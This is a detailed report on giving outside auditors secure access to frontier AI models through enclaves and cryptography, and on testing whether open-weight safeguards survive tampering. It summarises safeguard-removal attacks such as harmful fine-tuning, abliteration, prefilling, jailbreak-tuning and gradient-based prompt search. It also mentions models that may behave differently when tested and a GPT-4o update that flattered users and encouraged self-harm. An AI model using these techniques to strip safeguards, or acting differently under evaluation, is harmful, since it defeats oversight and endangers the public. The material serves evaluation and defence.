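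Keeping the prompts secret is worthwhile even if the developer is honest. Prompts that stay in a company's logs can end up in its training data by accident, and the next model then does better on the test without being any safer. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models.

The enclave did less to protect the weights, since an ordinary commercial interface would also have kept them on Google's servers, out of the auditors' reach. The auditors gained privacy but no deeper access, because they still only sent prompts and read replies.

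Their privacy also had gaps, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. They had hoped to run Gemini using only open-source components, so that the auditors could inspect all of the code or restrict it to approved functions. Replacing Google's proprietary components was too much work, so some code went in unchecked, which AVERI knew and accepted.

Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also sign and check the attestation report used to verify the enclave. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild it exactly because each build includes private signing keys. An auditor who suspected Google of wanting to read the prompts would get little reassurance from this arrangement. A different cloud company, an independent attestation service, or a build that outsiders can reproduce would help.

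Trask and colleagues think the main bottleneck is still legal agreements and code review, as it was in 2024, rather than computing power. But larger models will create technical problems too. At 8 bits per weight, an 80 GB chip can hold at most 80 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 chips. The team behind the 2024 pilot warns that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information about a model. Trask and colleagues plan to run double-blind tests on large clusters next.

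### Looking inside a model through an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, wants to give auditors much more than replies. Its work began with Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, who argued that auditors need to study models' internals and looked for secure ways to let them. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the design that followed. They write for Tinfoil, a company that hosts enclaves and supplied them for Pour Demain's trial. The design offers four operations:

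- Activation capture copies the model's activations while it is answering, so that an auditor can train probes on them.
- Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations, which can strengthen or weaken a concept. An auditor could weaken the concept of being tested and see whether the model behaves worse.
- Expert-routing analysis is for models that send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. It records which experts handle which tokens, and an auditor could compare the experts that handle dangerous questions with those that handle harmless ones.
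- Input gradients give the small changes to an input that would most affect the output. An auditor can use them to search for prompts that get past a safeguard.

All four leave the weights unchanged, so they can't replace a test in which the auditor retrains the model as an attacker would.

Because exported activations and gradients can give away the weights, Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors everything that leaves the enclave.

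*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar architecture and describes three ways to deploy it. Each distributes trust differently, so a developer who rejects one may accept another.

Pour Demain has tested part of its design on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights. The trial ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips and used vLLM-Lens, an interpretability tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The tool works on the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to.

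Working only on the residual stream limits which techniques auditors can use, and *vLLM-Lens* acknowledges that its tool covers a relatively small subset of those possible. But the restriction makes it harder to steal weights. The simplest attack requires the input and output of a single matrix. An auditor who exports two successive readings of the residual stream doesn't get these, because the model performs several operations between the readings, some of them nonlinear.

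The trial shows that existing interpretability tools can run on a very large model in an enclave. Because GLM-5.1's weights were already public, the trial doesn't show that a developer would put a secret model there or that the export controls would stop a determined thief.

Pour Demain and OpenMined scheduled a public event in Brussels for 16 November 2026 to present a proposal for a European pilot, with European Commission officials on the panel. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) gives the programme. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also lists secure access for independent third parties among its priorities.

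### Why inspection slows an enclave down

Running GLM-5.1 in an enclave slowed ordinary text generation by 6.7%, and slowed generation with vLLM-Lens attached by 33.4%. The tool itself does little extra work, and most of the difference comes from how the CPU communicates with the GPUs.

The GPUs do nearly all of a model's arithmetic, and the CPU sends them instructions. In an enclave the arithmetic runs at full speed, because data inside a GPU is not encrypted. Messages between the CPU and a GPU are slower, because the sender has to encrypt each one and copy it to a shared staging area, and the receiver has to fetch and decrypt it.

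Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that issuing one instruction on Nvidia's B300 chips took 7.4 microseconds without the enclave and 26 with it. If a model needs 1,000 instructions to generate a token, the extra time could add up to about 19 milliseconds per token.

vLLM, the software that runs the model, normally avoids most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of instructions once and then replaying it on the GPU with a single command per token. But a replay would skip the Python code that vLLM-Lens inserts to copy the activations as each layer runs, so the tool turns the recordings off. The CPU then has to send every instruction separately, and each one incurs the delay.

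McCann-Sayles and Verma confirmed this explanation by turning off the recordings without attaching the tool. Their timings for this comparison appear to come from a different model, which they don't name.

| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown from enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings on, no tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recordings off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
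| Recordings off, vLLM-Lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning off the recordings accounts for most of the increase, and attaching the tool adds only about five percentage points. The table also shows a much bigger slowdown without an enclave, where a run with vLLM-Lens took 3.5 times as long as an ordinary run. An auditor with a copy of the weights would lose that time too. With the enclave, the run took 4.9 times as long as an ordinary one. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that keeping the recordings for layers the auditor isn't studying would recover some of the lost time.

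How much an enclave slows a model down depends heavily on the task. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1% extra delay for a model with 32 billion weights and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Long inputs keep the GPU busy with arithmetic, so the messages take up a small share of the time. Verma and Drean measured from about 1% to over 100% extra time per generated token. The slowdown was greatest when running few requests at once on software not adapted to enclaves.

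Verma and Drean also fine-tuned open models inside enclaves. With Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300 chips, updating all the weights was 21.0% slower than without an enclave. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, was 29.7% slower because it involves less arithmetic but nearly as many messages. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which has an interest in making enclaves look efficient, but they report larger slowdowns than Nvidia's claim of "nearly identical throughput" suggests. They weren't conducting an audit, but slowdowns of this size would not stop an auditor from fine-tuning a model in an enclave.

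### How enclaves can fail

Attestation identifies the software in an enclave but doesn't show whether that software is safe. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists dangers that its enclaves don't protect against, including flawed code for running the model, an application that logs its own data, and a dishonest administrator in charge of attestation or releasing keys. The machine's owner can also turn it off.

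Such flaws turn up even in expensive systems. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them severe, that the security firm Trail of Bits found in the enclaves WhatsApp uses to run AI features on private messages. One lesson was that software in an enclave should never trust data that the attestation report doesn't cover. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in a position paper that enclaves are very hard to use securely, and finds that mature software for releasing secrets only after a successful attestation is still lacking.

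The hardware can fail as well. Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier enclaves by observing side effects of a computation, such as its timing, and by deliberately causing errors in a chip. Manufacturers have fixed many of these flaws, but in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from up-to-date enclaves, including keys for signing attestation reports. A thief with a signing key could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave and trick a developer into sending it the weights.

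Nvidia explicitly excludes physical attacks from the threats its enclaves are meant to stop, so security depends partly on who hosts the machine. In the Gemini test, the machine was in Google's own data centre, where a physical attack would mainly have endangered the auditors' prompts. If the auditor or a third party hosts the machine, the weights are at risk instead. Verma and Drean also note that data travels unencrypted between GPUs of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Pour Demain's trial used eight H200s. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret might insist on newer chips that encrypt those links, or on keeping the machine in its own building.

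### Can cryptography replace the hardware?

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust chip manufacturers, but it makes even a small model roughly ten thousand times slower. Enclaves often slow ordinary text generation by only a few per cent.

Methods that split a computation between several parties need a formal specification, which is hard to write for an investigation that calls for judgement. *Auditor in a box* instead suggests putting a language model that both sides trust in a sealed machine, where it could study their secrets and report only its conclusion. Both sides would have to trust that model's judgement and its ability to resist manipulation by the model it is auditing.

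Zero-knowledge proofs solve a narrower problem. With such a proof, a developer can show that a certain reply came from a certain set of weights without revealing the weights. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which makes it impossible to swap them later without detection.
2. The developer runs the model on the auditor's prompt. Software turns the run into a huge set of equations, one for each addition and multiplication, and combines them into a few equations between polynomials.
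3. The auditor checks those equations at random points. If the developer changed any step, the two sides of an equation become different polynomials. Two different polynomials of limited degree are equal at only a few points, so a random check almost certainly exposes the change.

The developer still sees the prompt, so a zero-knowledge proof alone can't provide a double-blind test. Such proofs are also slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 1,000 runs would take about ten days.

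An auditor can save time by checking a random sample. Suppose the developer has already committed to all 1,000 replies and faked 5% of them. Checking 60 at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake and takes 15 hours instead of ten days. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by MIRI, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, relies on this kind of sampling. It proposes checking the records on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup "if and when they mature".

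### Which operations are available?

The table below compares the two enclave systems with the interfaces that developers sell to their customers. "Demonstrated" means that someone has done it with a large language model, and "designed only" means that the system is meant to allow it or could run the necessary code. In principle PySyft can run any code that both sides approve, including code that edits a temporary copy of the weights, but OpenMined's pilots used it only for queries. Commercial interfaces do well on fine-tuning because some developers already offer hosted training services, although they decide which data and methods to accept. (Remote interpretability platforms offer several of the other operations, but on models whose weights are already public.)

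| Operation | Commercial interface | Enclave with PySyft | Enclave with Pour Demain's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Demonstrated | Demonstrated on a closed model | Demonstrated on an open model |
| Read activations | Unsupported | Designed only | Demonstrated on an open model |
| Steer | Unsupported | Designed only | Designed only |
| Take gradients | Unsupported | Designed only | Designed only, for inputs |
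| Fine-tune | Demonstrated, within the developer's limits | Designed only | Unsupported |
| Edit weights | Unsupported | Designed only | Unsupported |
| Export weights | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

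## Does testing tamper resistance before an open-weight release require the weights?

Testers need to be able to change a model's weights in any way that a future user could, but they don't need to hold a copy of them. An intermediary could meet almost all of their needs by making the changes they choose and letting them study the altered model. Existing fine-tuning services allow only some of these changes, and a safeguard that survives those can still fail against the others.

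### Why the released model is the wrong thing to test

Customers of a closed model use it more or less as the developer set it up, with its filters and monitoring in place. People who download a model can switch the filters off and retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

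Most users don't need the skill to do this themselves, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced user could extract from its weights. (The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.)

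Developers also cannot undo a mistake in an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A useful test therefore measures how much tampering a safeguard withstands. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this to how household safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open.

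Few developers report testing tamper resistance before an open-weight release. Meta apparently didn't include tampering when it tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 for safety, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that developers of open-weight models test them thoroughly with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. That model is OpenAI's gpt-oss, the subject of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

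### How developers try to make safeguards last

Because ordinary safety training hides knowledge without removing it, developers have tried several ways to make safeguards harder to undo.

TAR (tampering attack resistance), the method introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), trains a model against simulated attacks. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for several steps, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the original weights and *a*(θ) for the weights after attack *a*, TAR looks for weights that minimise

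E[*H*(*a*(θ))] + λ·*R*(θ).

Here *H* measures harmfulness after an attack, E is the average over the simulated attacks, *R* measures the damage to ordinary abilities, and λ sets how much that damage counts.

Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's harmless abilities too. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain that it links the two kinds of ability through their gradients. Let *h* be the gradient of the model's error on harmful text and *b* the gradient of its error on harmless text. A small step of harmful fine-tuning, of size η, changes the error on harmless text by about −η(*h*·*b*). SEAM trains the model until *h* and *b* point in opposing directions, which makes *h*·*b* negative, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful text also increases its error on harmless text.

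Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a trained model. Many do this by scrambling the model's activations. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, points those activations in a direction unrelated to the original and leaves the activations for harmless text unchanged.

The remaining approach is to keep the subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) flagged any training document that contained at least two keywords from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. This flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The stricter version of their filter removed every flagged document. The milder version, used only in the last stage of training, passed flagged documents to a small language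 model to identify which were really about the dangerous topics. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

### What a tampering test measures

A tamper test limits the attack to a set number of training steps, amount of data or amount of computing time. Testers then measure how much harmful ability the attack has restored and how much general ability is left.

Many researchers measure harmful ability with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores about 25%. Others use StrongREJECT, which rates replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complies.

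Testers need the general score because an attack can damage a model so badly that it is of little use to a criminal, even if it agrees to every request. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-8B as harmful as they could by StrongREJECT's standard, and its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%.

A safeguard can also make a model less capable. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) attacked eleven models with 500 steps of fine-tuning and tested them every 100 steps. Each time, they multiplied the model's error rate on WMDP-Bio by its average score on general tests, so a model had to be both safe and capable to do well. A version of Llama 3 8B protected by TAR came last. Its average error rate on WMDP-Bio was 91.7%, higher than the 75% expected from random guessing, so it was probably failing to give valid answers. Its average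 score on the general tests was 14.4%.

This measure has its own weakness, because it also gives high scores to models that never knew much biology. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini scored highest, although it has no special defence against tampering.

### Safeguards that withstand prompts but not tampering

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of the two kinds of attack in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress dangerous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each. Another TAR model, published by its developers, brought the total to 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or activations. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples.

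The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio for the original model and the best version from three of the methods. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes activations towards random values. The last column shows the quality of longer answers on ordinary topics, rated out of 10.

| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
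| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A tester who could only send prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model trained with it could barely write a sensible answer.

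Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could reveal a model's vulnerability to prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that it kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models. All of these models come from the same 8-billion-weight original, so others may behave differently.

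Hossain and colleagues tested a wider range, running nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, five of them with added defences. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, making 7,560 runs in total. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score for general ability.

Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, with a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. The most effective attack on 14 of the models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with wording meant to trick a model into complying. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as 8-billion-weight models from the same families.

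TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But the protected model scored only 18% on general ability before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one.

### Small changes in a test can reverse its result

Developers of new safeguards often report that the safeguards survive thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguard, the best last only several hundred steps.

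Qi and colleagues show how such a gap can arise. They re-examined RepNoise and TAR using the published models and, at first, the original code and settings. In one set of tests, they reran three attacks that TAR had reportedly withstood, fully or partly, using five random seeds for each. A seed determines chance details such as the order of the training examples. The original study had reported WMDP-Bio scores of around 25% for two of the attacks and 45% for the third. For all three, the highest-scoring of the five new runs exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The original results were within the range of the new ones, so they were not mistakes, but an attacker can rerun an attack with different seeds until one succeeds.

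Other changes mattered as well:

- Replacing the original training program with a widely used public one made the attacks more reliable.
- Adjusting how quickly the model learned at the start and end of an attack turned an attack on TAR that sometimes failed into one that consistently worked.
- Putting the test questions in the chat format the model was built for raised the score of an early TAR model from about 25% to over 45%, with no tampering at all. The model now answered in full sentences, so people or another language model had to read its replies to find the answers.

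Neither method had removed the knowledge it targeted. Training on a hundred harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions, and the TAR model's biology score recovered after training on text that the method was supposed to leave alone.

The original TAR study reported an average over 28 "adversaries". Qi and colleagues note that 20 of the 28 used for biology were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. An attacker needs only one attack to work, so the worst result is more informative than the average.

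Whether a defence passes can also depend on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Once tuned, Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence in the comparison. A developer could mislead readers by publishing only the first result, even though it is accurate.

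Kuo and colleagues attacked models protected by TAR and SEAM with two well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning or other training. Abliteration removes the part of a model's internal signal most closely associated with refusing, and prefilling supplies the start of the model's reply. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, abliteration raised the share of harmful requests that got past SEAM from 2% to 73% on one set of questions and from 0% to 96% on another. With TAR, the share on the first set rose less, from 5% to 26%.

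Those figures favor the attacker because they count a request as successful if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it. When the researchers chose a single version in advance, using separate questions, it still got 58% of the first set past SEAM. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar failures in three other models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard like SEAM.

### Models that never learned the subject

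Filtering the training data has produced the most durable safeguard so far. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and then tried to teach the filtered ones the missing biology. The filtered models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, presumably because the filtered models had learned little of it in the first place.

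The 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is getting good training data. WMDP, the project that supplied their biology texts and questions, cost more than $200,000, and a dataset of truly dangerous information would be harder to assemble.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model, because the filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. Filtering also seems to work for detailed scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language.

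These were small models without the usual training to follow instructions, and the researchers tested them on multiple-choice questions. A developer planning to release a far more capable model can't assume that its own filter will work as well, so it has to test the filter by tampering with that model.

### What a fine-tuning service leaves out

The table shows which types of tampering would be possible through an ordinary fine-tuning service, where customers supply only data. It covers the types that Casper and colleagues list and the two attacks that Kuo and colleagues used.

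| Type of tampering | What it does | Could a fine-tuning service support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on new data | Yes, if the developer stops screening the data |
| Backdoor insertion | Trains in a hidden response to a trigger | Often, through the training data |
| Distillation | Trains another model on this one's outputs | Partly, if testers can make enough queries |
| Prefilling | Starts the model's reply | Only if testers can write part of the reply |
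| Steering | Changes activations during a run | No |
| Pruning | Sets some weights to zero | No |
| Quantization | Rounds the weights | No |
| Merging | Combines the weights with another model's | No |
| Direct edits, including abliteration | Changes chosen weights | No |

Developers of closed models normally reject harmful training data. Casper and colleagues expect a developer to drop that restriction when it uses a fine-tuning service as a step towards open release, because the developer will want to see what people would do with the model.

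A fixed menu of attacks can only make a safeguard look as strong as it is or stronger. If *A* contains every attack within an attacker's budget and *M* contains only those on the menu, then

max over *M* of harm ≤ max over *A* of harm.

Testing with additional attacks can reveal more harm, never less. The gap between what a narrower and a wider set of attacks reveals may also grow over time, because developers can train their models to resist the attacks they expect testers to use. SEAM, for example, was designed to survive fine-tuning, but a direct edit bypassed it.

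How much a menu misses in practice is less certain. When Che and colleagues compared their 11 attacks across the 65 models, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success. Pruning tended to work on the same models as simple prompt attacks, and fine-tuning was usually the strongest attack. This suggests that the results of a few well-chosen attacks could predict how well many others would work.

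But those 11 attacks didn't include merging or quantization, and Che and colleagues cite other work in which quantization weakened unlearning. A pattern that explains most of the variation between attacks can still fail to account for the one that matters. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) found that even random noise can weaken safety training while leaving the model coherent. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have yet to try pruning, merging, quantization and several other methods as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. Until they do, nobody can choose a short menu of attacks with much confidence.

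### Would arbitrary edits be enough if only scores could leave?

A developer might reply that the menu is too restrictive, and instead offer testers a sealed machine where they can run any code on a temporary copy of the weights. The testers could prune, merge and edit the weights as they liked, but the machine would release only the final scores.

Such scores take up almost no space. Suppose testers run nine attacks with 40 settings each and receive two percentages per run. At 7 bits per percentage, the scores total 630 bytes, while a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 GB. The limits on outgoing data described earlier would easily protect the weights.

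But testers who saw only scores would have missed some of the most important findings. Qi and colleagues found out why TAR resisted certain attacks by plotting the model's error and the size of its gradients at each step. Both rose sharply at the start, which suggested that the attack was damaging the model before it could learn anything. They then designed a gentler attack that worked. From the final score alone, a tester would have known that the first attack failed but would have had to guess why. The chat-format problem was also discovered because someone read the model's replies.

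Testers could get this information without taking the weights. Recording the error and gradient size for 1,000 steps in each of the 360 runs, at 16 bits per number, would produce 1.44 MB, less than 0.01% of the model's size. A thousand replies of 2 kilobytes each would add 2 MB. Abliteration requires examining the model's activations closely, but the testers' code could do that inside the machine and discard the results. So the objection is largely right if testers receive training curves and samples of text as well as scores.

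Tse and colleagues write that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and internal states. Testers do need to be able to do everything that full access allows, but that doesn't mean they need their own copy of the weights.

The machine would still have to give testers an attacker's working conditions. They would need to bring in public training programs and other models to merge with, try new ideas without waiting days for approval, and have enough computing power for hundreds of runs. They would sometimes also want to keep their attack code secret, for the same reason that auditors hide test questions.

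Most of the tools for testing tamper resistance without handing over the weights exist. Engineers have fine-tuned large models in enclaves, and PySyft could in principle run code that edits the weights. But nobody has demonstrated a full tampering test of an unreleased model this way. For now, testers need either the weights or permission to modify the model freely on the developer's computers.

### What secrecy is worth when release is near

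A developer that plans to publish a model's weights next month seems to have little reason to withhold them from testers now. If the release goes ahead, a leak only gives the public the weights a few weeks early, and thieves have little incentive to steal something that will soon be free.

This reasoning assumes that the model will pass the test. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release if the model crosses certain risk thresholds, such as those for biological or cyber weapons. A leaked copy would then be a model that the developer had decided was too dangerous to publish. For models with intermediate risks, Tse and colleagues suggest alternatives such as offering the model only through an interface, which would make the weights a valuable commercial secret again.

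A short period of secrecy can be useful even when a test goes well. Citing the risk of misuse, the developer of GLM-5.3 first gave access to selected security partners, who examined the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights last. A leak in the first stage would have removed the defenders' head start.

But the risk of a leak has to be compared with the risk of not testing. In an invented example, developers plan 1,000 releases, 100 of which are too dangerous to publish, and giving testers a copy leads to a leak 1% of the time. If the tests catch all 100 and the developers cancel those releases, about one dangerous model still leaks. Without the tests, all 100 would be published. Real tests miss things, but the leak rate would still have to be very high before secrecy became a good reason to publish a model untested. Developers also have a reason to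 build the sealed machine, because it could prevent the remaining leak.

Open release also makes it easier to catch a developer who has one model tested and releases another. The testers can record a fingerprint of the weights they examined, and anyone who downloads the published file can check it against that fingerprint.

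## Can outsiders fine-tune a model with an attacker's budget?

Outside auditors could train a model the way a well-funded attacker would, even without holding its weights. They would need a large computing cluster whose operator can't see their data and doesn't block dangerous material. Parts of such a service already exist, but in the best-documented test of this kind, the developer did all the training.

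Tamper-resistance tests measure how much work it takes to break a safeguard. In worst-case fine-tuning, testers assume that an attacker will break the safeguards, and they measure how dangerous the model can then become. The two results can differ greatly, because a small model may lose its safeguards in minutes and still lack the knowledge to help anyone build a weapon.

### Who is the attacker?

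How dangerous a model can become depends on the attacker's budget. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of attacker. The right-hand column adds what an auditor would need to imitate each one.

| Attacker | Means | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools | The ability to send prompts |
| Skilled developer | One machine and public tools for fine-tuning or editing | A few days on one machine |
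| Professional team | The engineering skill to fine-tune the whole model and build agents with it | A cluster and experienced engineers |
| Well-resourced actor | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | A budget of millions and data that are hard to get |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by money and five other attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure and time. Developers often leave their assumptions about these attributes unstated. Zhang wants them to write an attacker profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and then choose an attacker weak enough for the model to pass.

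A profile also makes a warning more informative. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That is more useful to a government than a general statement that the model might be dangerous.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, access to specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could train the finished model substantially further. OpenAI's own researchers took the attacker's role before the company published the weights in August 2025.

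The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without damaging its general abilities. The researchers also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology with a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking challenges.

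They then needed to decide what level of capability would be too high. OpenAI's safety policy sets a threshold called "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below this threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. If that judgment was correct and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it would be below the threshold too.

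The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the final version of the model, puts o3 ahead on that test as well. The hacking version came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level challenges. The model card also compares the models with human experts:

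| Test | Human score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | 40% (average) | All scored higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (strong individual expert), 80% (experts' consensus) | All beat the individual, none beat the consensus |
| 108 questions on errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median expert) | All scored lower |
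| 156 questions on errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (strong individual expert) | All scored lower |
| Attacks on five simulated computer networks | Not measured | None completed any, even with hints |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions had not reached the High threshold in either field.

SecureBio, working with OpenAI, ran four more automated biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. Based on all these tests, OpenAI describes the fine-tuned model as less reliable and less thorough than o3.

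### Would the release add to the danger?

OpenAI also wanted to know whether publishing gpt-oss would give attackers much that they couldn't already get from other open models. It compared the fine-tuned versions with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

The comparison was uneven, however, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. Attackers could fine-tune the rivals too, so the release adds only the gap between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and equally well fine-tuned rivals. OpenAI instead measured the gap between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and the rivals as published. If fine-tuning improves the rivals, this comparison overstated how much gpt-oss added to the danger. It also left open how dangerous the rivals themselves could become.

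Judging each model against the ones already published has a wider problem. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. A developer who always compares a new model with last month's best open model may never see a large gap.

OpenAI's test also covered only some of what an attacker might try. The researchers briefly tried other training methods for hacking, with little effect, and found that letting several copies of the model vote on each answer didn't improve its biology scores. A more inventive attacker might have found something better. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

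### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked three outside parties to check its method: SecureBio, METR (an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models), and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and methods, and a one-hour question session with the researchers. It also showed them earlier results from o4-mini, a closed model that it had fine-tuned similarly.

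The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging lab protocols and wrote a new test whose questions had never been online. But it declined to rerun every evaluation with a stronger set-up that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little improvement.

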